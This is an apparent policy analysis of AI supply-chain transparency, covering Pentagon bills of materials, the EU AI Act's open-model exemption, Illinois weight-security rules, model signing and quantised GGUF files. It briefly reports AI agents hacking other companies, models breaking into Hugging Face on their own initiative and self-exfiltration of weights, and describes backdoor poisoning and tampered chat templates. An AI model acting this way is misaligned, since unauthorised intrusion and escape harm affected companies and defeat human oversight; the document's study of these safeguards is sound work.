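Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro make a useful comparison, although the Pentagon is unlikely to buy either at present. Kimi is Chinese, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a "blow-up over contract terms" between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The labels in the table are based on what the two developers have published or, where they have published nothing, on a judgement about who is likely to hold the information.

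| Field | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | Who could test the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Public | Public | Anyone, for the published name; only the host or its auditor, for the running copy |
| Supplier | Public: Anthropic | Public: Moonshot AI | Anyone |
| Origin, if it means the developer's country | Public: United States | Public: China | Anyone |
| Lineage | Known only to the developer, except that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model | Public: further-trained from Kimi K3 | Someone with the weights of both parent and child |
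| Licence | Available under contract: the customer's terms | Public: a licence specific to the model | Anyone who has the text |
| Integrity reference | Known only to the developer, and perhaps its cloud hosts | Public: anyone can hash the files | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Guardrails and filters | Available under contract; public in outline | Available under contract, from whoever hosts the model | The host, or an auditor it admits |
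| Training datasets, versions and hashes | Known only to the developer | Known only to the developer | An auditor with the data and training records |
| Data processing history | Known only to the developer | Known only to the developer | An auditor with the data and training records |
| Creator and country of origin of all the data | Unknown | Unknown | Probably nobody, for text collected from the web |

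Kimi does better on the model fields, because anyone can obtain its files and Moonshot has named its parent model. The two models' training data is equally opaque to the public, but some bidders would know more about it than others. Anthropic could fill in most of its missing entries if it signed the contract itself and was willing to disclose them. A firm that downloaded Kimi could give a full entry only for its own fine-tuning.

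A strict reading would therefore exclude most open-weight models, including American ones, while leaving closed models eligible if their developers cooperate. It might even exclude fully open models. Ai2 can publish a dataset and its hash, but if the dataset contains millions of web pages, nobody can name the author and country of every page. The Pentagon would probably have to accept "unknown" for some fields, or it could buy very little AI. Congress or the Pentagon's rule-writers should specify which fields may be unknown and what the contractor must do before giving that answer.

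### How SPDX and CycloneDX record a model

The amendment requires a machine-readable list but does not specify a format. Most software bills of materials use SPDX or CycloneDX, and both formats can now describe AI models.

SPDX, which the Linux Foundation maintains, represents a system as a set of elements joined by relationships. Version 3.0, released in 2024, added profiles for AI models and for datasets. A record for Kimi K3.1 Pro would have one element for that model, another for Kimi K3, and a "descendantOf" relationship from the first to the second. A "trainedOn" relationship would connect the model to each dataset. Each dataset's element can record the dataset's size, known biases and confidentiality, and how its makers collected and preprocessed it.

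CycloneDX, which began at the software security non-profit OWASP, puts more of this information inside the model's own entry. Since version 1.5, released in 2023, it has had a component type for machine-learning models. The entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro would hold its supplier, version, licence and hashes, and would name Kimi K3 as an ancestor in the "pedigree" field. A model card inside the entry covers the architecture, training approach, datasets and test results. The author can describe a dataset there or list it as a separate component.

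Either format would work for most of the amendment's fields, and consistent naming matters more than the choice of format. If one contractor lists a dataset by its title and another lists it by its download address, a search for the title will miss the second contractor's entry. Hashes would solve this only when both contractors hold identical copies.

For comparison with the amendment, the US Commerce Department's 2021 minimum for ordinary software bills of materials has seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other unique identifiers, its dependencies, the author of the list and the time of the list's last update. A 2025 draft revision from the US cybersecurity agency CISA would add a hash, a licence, the tool that generated the list and the stage of development at which it did so.

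Bynum's amendment goes much further than either on models and data, but it omits the author and date of the list itself, which would be easy to add. A list that the developer's engineers compiled during training deserves more trust than one that a reseller assembled from a model card two years later, but the two could look the same under the amendment. The 2021 minimum also requires authors to mark "known unknowns", places where they know their account of the dependencies is incomplete. SPDX and CycloneDX can both record this, so a contractor could mark Kimi's list of datasets as incomplete instead of guessing.

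### A complete list can still be false

Suppose a model card names ten training datasets, and a host copies all ten into its filing with every field filled in. The list looks complete, but it contains a false entry if the developer described one of the datasets wrongly. If the developer trained on an eleventh dataset without disclosing it, the list would be misleading even if all ten entries were true.

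These two faults need different checks. An auditor who obtains the ten datasets can hash them, read samples and compare them with their descriptions, but these checks wouldn't reveal the eleventh. To find it, the auditor needs a separate record of what the training program read, such as storage logs. Software that writes the list automatically as training runs could help, if the developer can't edit the record afterwards. Omissions are much easier to find among software dependencies, because a scanner can search the host's installed programs for libraries that the contractor left out.

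The Pentagon could check the Kimi file's hash in an afternoon. It could also test the claimed descent from Kimi K3, though with less certainty. Entries that identify the model are the easiest to test, but the accuracy of the entries most relevant to poisoning depends on the developer's honesty and care.

Penalties would only partly improve the accuracy of bills of materials. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies to the government to get paid can owe up to three times the government's losses. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its own training accurately. But a company hosting Moonshot's Kimi model that copied Moonshot's mistake in good faith would probably face no penalty, and US law has little power over a Chinese publisher with no contract. If the Pentagon also rejected any list with a blank field, honest contractors would lose business to those willing to make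 up plausible entries.

### Filing the list in confidence

Under the amendment, contractors would file their bills of materials with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer rather than publish them, which addresses much of the commercial objection to disclosing training data. Defence officials would have 180 days from enactment to issue guidance on storing the bills, with strict access controls, digital signatures, secure sharing and central repositories. Federal freedom-of-information law already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Given these protections, competition would not be a good enough reason for a developer to refuse to file.

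The security objection is stronger. A central repository would collect the filters, access paths and suppliers of many military AI systems in one place, so a single breach could expose them all. The amendment also requires the list to include "credentials the artificial intelligence system uses", which, read literally, could mean working passwords or keys. The rule-writers should limit this requirement to the type of credential and the person responsible for it, and keep the descriptions of filters in a separate file that fewer people can read.

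Confidential filing also means fewer people can catch mistakes. A university researcher who finds poisoned text in a dataset could not look up which military systems were trained on it, and a rival developer could not report a false lineage. The Pentagon could restore some of this scrutiny by publishing the fields whose contents are already public, such as the model's name, licence and declared parent, while keeping the data and security fields confidential. For an open-weight model, it could also publish the hash. Systems whose existence is secret would need an exception.

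### What the fiscal 2026 act already requires

Bynum's list is still a proposal, but the fiscal 2026 act, in force since 18 December 2025, contains three provisions that partly overlap with it.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for contractors' AI systems that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and counterfeit parts, and then to make contractors follow it. The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, and it counts weights and training data as parts of the system.

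For a closed developer that signs a contract, this could cover nearly the whole history of the model. For Kimi, it would cover the host but not Moonshot. The training data would count as part of the protected system, but Moonshot, the only company that holds the data, would have no duty to protect it. Section 1513 handles this difference better than Bynum's amendment because it directs the Pentagon to adjust the requirements to the contractor's actual task. A host might have to secure and check its copy of the weights, but not account for training it took no part in.

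Section 1532 concerns named foreign AI products, and Basumallik and colleagues describe the act as banning products such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Enforcing a ban by name would require a bill of materials that records both a model's supplier and its lineage. In 2025 the US company Perplexity published R1 1776, a further-trained version of DeepSeek's R1. The supplier field for that model would list Perplexity, and only the lineage field would identify DeepSeek. DeepSeek has also published models built on Meta's weights, for which only the supplier field would identify DeepSeek. Anyone enforcing the ban would also have to decide how far it extends to models derived from a banned one.

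Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, security, testing and development documentation. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must use this framework to assess every "major" system, meaning one that has at least 500 users a year and is not solely for research or testing. A powerful model that forty analysts use for targeting decisions could fall below that threshold.

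Progress has been slow, partly because Congress set slow deadlines:

- **Section 1513:** The Pentagon owed Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, but the act sets no deadline for the framework itself. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still wrote about both the framework and the contract rules as work to come.
- **Section 1532:** The nearest thing to an official account of foreign models in the Pentagon may be a report that the neighbouring section 1512 required by 31 August 2026. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the report must assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". It goes to congressional committees, and the section does not require the Pentagon to publish it.
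- **Section 1533:** The deadline for setting up the team was 1 June 2026. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028.

Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the Pentagon will give much weight to security requirements that slow it down. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo from Secretary Hegseth that contains the phrase "speed wins". They also cite a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing processes so it can adopt the most advanced models quickly.

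The Pentagon probably doesn't need Bynum's amendment to start collecting these lists. Section 1513 lets it impose supply-chain practices on contractors, and section 1533 directs it to set standards for development documentation, so it could add a bill of materials to either framework. It could begin with fields that a contractor can fill in and somebody can test, such as the hash, declared parent model and software dependencies. It could also require closed developers to open their training records to a cleared auditor. Open-weight hosts would give the Pentagon the model file and mark the training history as unknown.

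## The EU AI Act and its exemption for open models

Under the EU AI Act, the company that develops a model and first makes it available in the EU must document it, even if it never signs a contract with a user. The Act therefore covers open-weight publishers that GSA's clause and the Pentagon's rules mostly do not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat first uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. By that standard, Moonshot became a "provider" when it put Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face.

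The duties apply to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines include any model that took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow its guidelines when it enforces these duties.

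### Four duties, two of which an open model escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what every provider must do:

- **Technical documentation:** Record how it trained and tested the model, with evaluation results, and give this to the authorities on request.
- **Information for downstream providers:** Explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build it into their own AI systems.
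- **Copyright policy:** Comply with EU copyright law, including by finding and respecting opt-outs from data mining.
- **Public summary:** Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.)

Article 54 adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

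A provider whose model qualifies as open source is exempt from the first two duties and doesn't need a representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes weights, architecture and usage information is already transparent about the model, but hasn't necessarily revealed much about the training data or copyright compliance.

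This reasoning works better for some parts of the documentation than for others. Anyone with the weights can rerun an evaluation or inspect the architecture, but they can't recover the training process from the weights, and the exemption removes the duty to record it. A qualifying publisher in China also needs no representative in the EU, so customers and regulators may have nobody there to ask.

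### Testing two licences

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must meet conditions on its licence, on payment and on what it publishes. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the original developer or to distribute modified versions under the same terms. It may also include proportionate safety restrictions. The Commission would reject a licence that allows only research use, forbids redistribution or requires large companies to get separate permission.

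A provider qualifies for the exemption only if it doesn't charge for access, use, modification or distribution. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but it doesn't qualify if users can access the model only through its own paid or advertising-funded website. The Commission also treats a demand for personal data as a kind of payment, unless the provider uses the data solely for security.

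Finally, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and enough information for others to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. It doesn't have to publish training data or code, so an open-weight model can qualify for the exemption without meeting GSA's definition of a Fully Open Model.

The French company Mistral AI released its Mistral 3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to eWEEK's *Mistral 3 Launches for Open AI Era* (2025). Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, provided that people keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed, so it clearly meets the exemption's licence requirement. Mistral also sells hosted access, but this shouldn't count as charging for the model because customers can download the weights for free. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, should qualify for the exemption as long as Mistral's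 usage information is adequate.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 does not qualify for the exemption because it requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for a separate licence. The Commission gives user thresholds as an example of a disqualifying restriction. The threshold disqualifies the whole licence, even though it does not affect small firms. Meta's bans on certain dangerous uses might be acceptable by themselves if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Without the exemption, Meta must provide full documentation for Llama 3.1, but it has until August 2027 because it released the model before the duties began.

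### Systemic risk and published weights

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, and may argue that the model is less capable than is typical for that amount of training compute.

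Openness is a good reason to require less paperwork for a modest model, but a much weaker reason to exempt one that could help someone attack a power grid, because an attacker can remove the safeguards from a copy of the published weights. Providers of these models must supply the ordinary documentation and also meet the duties in Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties as model evaluations with adversarial testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. In its guidelines, the Commission counts theft of the weights as a serious incident that providers must report, including cases where the model copies out its own weights.

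Most providers can show compliance through the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its security chapter asks signatories to decide which attackers they must withstand, keep a register of where they store unreleased weights, restrict and encrypt access, vet staff who can reach the weights, and check training data for tampering. The transparency chapter includes a form with a field for "model authenticity". A provider that runs a service can enter its web address there, and one that distributes files can enter a hash, which, unlike the address, identifies particular weights.

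The Code's security commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, since there is no point in keeping weights secret once anyone can download them. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Both rules are reasonable for theft but poorly suited to tampering. An intruder who alters a mediocre closed model can harm a hospital that uses it, even if better models are available for download. After release, publishers of open weights still need to protect assets such as their signing keys, their accounts on download sites and any service they run themselves. Download sites are realistic targets. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Act's enforcement, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face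 on their own initiative.

A workable duty would require the provider to protect the weights from theft and alteration until their release. After that, the provider would publish a signed hash, protect the signing key and the official download page, and warn users if either were compromised. It couldn't be responsible for copies on other people's machines. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the model, which seems broad enough to support this reading, but the Code would be clearer if it treated theft and alteration separately.

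### What the regulator, the customer and the public receive

| Recipient | What a provider must normally give | If the model qualifies for the open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, and national authorities through it | Architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use, on request | No standing duty to prepare this documentation |
| Downstream providers | Intended tasks, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type, provenance and curation of the data | No duty |
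| Public | Summary of the training content | The same summary |

The Act treats trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. A provider can't refuse to give the AI Office its technical documentation just because it contains trade secrets, but Article 78 requires the authorities to keep them confidential. The Act also protects trade secrets and confidential business information in disclosures to downstream providers, so a developer can describe its data sources in general terms and withhold the rest. Under a recital in the Act, the public summary should be broad in coverage rather than technically detailed.

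This is better than GSA's trade-secret exemption because at least one outside body can inspect the evidence. But a hospital that buys a closed model won't normally know whether the AI Office has requested the documentation or checked it. The AI Office can still request information about an exempt open-weight model to check compliance, but a full training record may not exist.

### Two training summaries

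OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. Where the template asks for the most relevant websites it crawled, OpenAI gives categories such as "legal and government resources" and names no sites. OpenAI says the model isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one, and that OpenAI generated some of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models.

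Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for the open-weight Ministral 3 3B also reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names Mistral Small 3.1 as the model's parent and describes the text as a mixture of public datasets, user data and specialised technical datasets. The assessment *Ministral 3 3B*, by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found no list of crawled domains and no full list of large public datasets.

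An outsider can test some of Mistral's claims. Both Ministral 3 3B and its parent are available for download, so a researcher could look for traces of the parent in the smaller model. This wouldn't be simple, because a model with 24 billion parameters can't be compared parameter by parameter with one that has about 3 billion. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra has no parent, because only OpenAI has the weights.

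Neither company discloses enough for an outsider to check its training data. A newspaper could search its server logs for visits from GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI names, but a visit doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the newspaper's articles. The newspaper could also find its articles in Common Crawl, but Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, and OpenAI doesn't say which it used or what it filtered out. The public couldn't easily spot an omitted dataset either.

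OpenAI's training data summary dates its crawling from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Presumably, either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates cover more than OpenAI's own crawling, and a regulator could ask which. OpenAI also applies the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without a hash or other reference that would tie it to particular weights. Providers that continue training must update their summaries every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A model could therefore change several times while the same summary applies.

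*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for scoring these documents on transparency and on usefulness to people such as copyright holders. Mistral's summary for Ministral 3 3B scored 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra scored 66% and 47%, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*.

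Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a good summary. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 received a D and an F, respectively. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries that the group found and 46 models that appear to need one but have none, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kimi is on neither list, so the lists give little evidence of whether Moonshot has complied.

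### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

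- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- **Threshold for a modifier:** one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- **A typical fine-tune on 1 billion tokens:** 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

The modifier would have to train the whole model on about 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, which very few would do. If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model's training took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The ordinary-model figure lowers the threshold in this example to about 700 billion tokens.

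A developer who modifies a model and crosses the threshold needs to document only their own changes and the new data. If the original model had systemic risk, the developer also takes on the Article 55 duties and must notify the Commission.

The threshold spares small companies obligations they couldn't meet, but it is a poor test of integrity because a harmful change can take very little computing power. Fine-tuning on 250 malicious documents, enough for a backdoor in Anthropic's experiment, would be one example. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small modification had changed a model's systemic risk. Most altered models will still circulate without any new documentation under these rules. The Commission could fix part of this problem with little extra work by asking anyone who redistributes a modified model to name the model it was based on and publish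 a hash.

A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. It would then have to summarize training data it has never seen. Companies should check for such exclusions before choosing an open-weight model.

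When customers fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service, the developer usually keeps the new weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. They don't have to retrain those models, and if they no longer have information about the training data, they may disclose and justify the gap.

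The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order corrections or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became applicable on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), but not enforcement against general-purpose model providers.

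The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, GRIP reported, and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, downstream providers and whistleblowers. A company that builds on a closed model and can't get adequate documentation can now complain to a regulator with the power to demand it.

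In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

Accounts also differ on when the Commission may inspect a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that it can evaluate models before release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), these powers begin when a model reaches the market. The later date fits better with the guidelines, in which the Commission offers only informal cooperation during training. If the later date is right, the Commission's powers suit closed models much better than open-weight ones. It can order OpenAI to correct or withdraw GPT-6 Astra, but recalling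 an open-weight model would remove little more than the official download.

### Illinois and the protection of weights

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act explicitly requires covered developers to protect model weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access, as Nee describes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although many of its substantive duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

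The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in the US. An auditor could give customers of closed models some assurance that the developer has the controls it describes, which neither a model card nor the EU's public summary can provide.

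These thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, so a large developer still meets them if it publishes its weights. But deliberate publication isn't theft, and a customer who fine-tunes a downloaded copy under its licence isn't tampering with the developer's model. The Illinois Act is partly based on California's 2025 law, which requires developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. It would make sense to read the Illinois duty to prevent theft as also covering only unreleased weights, while still expecting developers to protect the official copy of a published model from alteration.

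Illinois may also treat companies that modify models more strictly than the EU. Its count of computing power includes the original training run and material modifications to an earlier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Suppose a bank with revenues of $2 billion fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In the EU, the bank would need to use another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to meet the Commission's test for a provider. In Illinois, the original training run alone exceeds the threshold, so the bank's status may depend on whether fine-tuning counts as training a frontier model. If it does, the bank could have to produce a safety framework and an annual audit for a model whose training it knows almost nothing about.

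## Signed model files and the quantised copies people run

The EU's code of practice and Bynum's proposed list for the Pentagon both allow a model's hash to be included, and a digital signature can show who published the model. But many people who use open-weight models run a compressed copy made by someone else, which the original publisher's signature doesn't cover.

### One signature for a folder of files

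A downloaded model is usually a folder containing the weights, often split across many files, along with configuration files, a tokenizer (which converts text into tokens) and sometimes code. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old, faulty configuration file, and both signatures would still be valid.

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts. Suppose a toy model has two files, weights.bin containing the letter b and config.json containing the letter c.

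1. The publisher hashes each file. The hash of weights.bin begins 3e23e816, and the hash of config.json begins 2e7d2c03.
2. The publisher writes both file names and both hashes in a list, the manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher puts the manifest and the signature in a separate file and releases it alongside the model, whose own files don't change.
5. The customer downloads everything, checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the two model files afresh and compares the results with the manifest.

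If somebody changes the contents of config.json to b, the file's hash will begin with 3e23e816 instead of 2e7d2c03, and the check will fail even though the weights are intact.

The signature protects the files only from the moment of signing. An insider could alter the weights between training and signing, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing as close as possible to the creation of the files. It also recommends checking them after download and again immediately before use. Files can change on the customer's own disk, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists this among the attacks to catch. But frequent checks take time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards, takes up to 26 seconds, compared with 34 seconds to save it. They made authentication of models up to 269 times faster than on an ordinary processor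 by moving the hashing to the graphics processor.

### Long-term keys and ten-minute certificates

The format works with several kinds of key. NVIDIA signs with a private key that it keeps, and publishes a certificate that customers use to check the signatures. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, customers download the model, its signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three, and the check would still succeed for a first-time customer. A government buyer should therefore get the certificate once through a separate channel and keep it. Somebody who stole the private key could also sign files as NVIDIA until the company revoked the certificate and customers learned of the revocation.

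Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-term keys by tying each signature to an account. Meiklejohn and colleagues set out the steps:

- The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that proves control of the account.
- The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, which issues a ten-minute certificate tying that key to the account.
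- The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log, which returns proof of the entry.
- The publisher releases the signature, certificate and proof with the model, and no longer needs the private key.

The log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid, so customers can still check the signature years later. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that checking adds only about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

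Sigstore leaves no old key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account could still produce a valid signature. Red Hat's signing-tool guide, *Model Transparency*, advises publishers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. A contract that accepts Sigstore signatures should name the person or team responsible for watching the log.

Customers also need to know which account should have signed the model. Anyone with a Google account can sign a model through Sigstore, so a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little. IBM's *Signature verification* tells customers of its Granite models to check for one email address and for IBM's own identity provider. The page writes the address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command. A case-sensitive check would accept only one version, so a contract should give the exact identity.

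### Who signs models in 2026

Several companies now sign models, but the practice is far from general:

- **NVIDIA** has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025.
- **IBM** signs all Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, as IBM announced with their release, although its instructions still call signing an experimental feature.
- **Red Hat** signs packaged models in its own registry, including a version of Granite 3.1, and Red Hat gives customers a public key to check them.
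- **Kaggle**, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has worked with OpenSSF on signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle checks the signature and displays the result.

The organisation that signs a model may not be the one that developed it. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but the customer relies on NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

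Automatic signing has its own weakness. In the Kaggle prototype, the signature comes from the uploader's account on the site, so somebody with a leaked access token for that account could perhaps upload a malicious model with a valid signature.

In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's work on AI, said that model hubs, the frameworks that load models and tools such as Ollama still needed to adopt signing. Ollama can download a model in the background the first time someone runs a script, so its users may never think to check the file. Hugging Face has long offered a different method, in which publishers sign each change they upload, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found it on fewer than 2% of models.

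A ministry that required a publisher's signature could buy Granite 4.0 today but would have to reject many other open-weight models. For now, it would do better to require a signature only where one exists. Where there is none, the supplier could hash and sign the files when it downloads them. This would reveal any change made after the download, but not one made before it.

### What a signature on the weights leaves out

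The OpenSSF format can cover every file in the folder, but if a publisher signs only the weights, or a customer checks only those, the chat template is unprotected. The template is a short piece of code that combines the user's message with any standing instructions into the text that the model receives. An attacker could add a line telling the model to recommend a particular supplier, and the weights would still match their hash. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that configuration files and post-processing scripts can also change what users see while the weights stay the same.

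Loading code, such as the custom code that comes with Kimi K3, is at least as dangerous because it runs on the customer's machine.

A requirement to sign "the model" is too vague. It should cover every file that the serving software reads or executes, including the template, tokenizer, configuration and code. By default, the signing tool skips files belonging to Git, a version-control program. This is usually harmless, but a contract should list any exclusions. OpenSSF plans to extend signatures to datasets and to the instruction files that AI agents read.

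### How quantisation breaks the link to the publisher

A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantised to roughly 4 bits per weight, it takes up between 4 and 5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. People often download such copies as GGUF files, which they can run with Ollama or the free program llama.cpp. The quantiser, the person who makes the copy, is usually not the model's developer.

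Two honestly made quantised copies of the same model can have different hashes because they store different scales. Quantisation replaces a block of weights with small whole numbers and a shared scale. Suppose a block holds 0.31, 0.62 and −0.95, and the program stores these as 1, 2 and −3. A scale of 0.31 gives back 0.31, 0.62 and −0.93, with a total squared error of 0.0004. A scale of 0.32 gives back 0.32, 0.64 and −0.96, with an error of 0.0006, so the program would use 0.31. But if tests on sample text show that −0.95 matters ten times as much as the other two weights, the weighted errors become 0.0040 and 0.0015, and the program would use 0.32.

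*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 study of GGUF files, writes the process as Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E). In words, the quantised file Q is the result of applying a transformation T to these inputs:

- **W:** the full-precision weights.
- **θ:** the recipe, which sets the number format for each part of the model.
- **C:** the calibration data, here an "importance matrix" that records how much each weight matters on sample text.
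- **M:** everything in the file besides weights, such as the tokenizer, chat template and descriptive metadata.
- **E:** the environment, which includes the version of the quantising program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

A signature on W fixes only one of these inputs. The quantised file Q has a different hash from W even when the quantiser is honest, so a customer can't check Q by comparing the two hashes. The customer could repeat the quantisation and compare the result with Q, which the study calls re-derivation, but that requires all the other inputs as well.

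Even the computing environment can change the quantised file, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0.10. If it does both operations in one step and rounds at the end, the answer is 0.09. Compilers differ in whether they combine the operations this way, and a tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale. When the researchers quantised one model on two types of computer with default settings, three of the four file types they tried differed between the computers. Turning off the combined operation made all four match.

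### The 198-repository study

In August 2026 the researchers selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each repository they read the header of one representative file and looked for retrievable source weights, the version of the quantising program, any importance matrix the quantiser had used, and a record of the environment. They also searched all 198 model cards for details missing from the headers.

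None of the 198 disclosed enough to meet their standard for re-derivation. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, but no file or card recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic setting used for the quantisation. GGUF has no standard field for this information, so publishers would have had to record it elsewhere.

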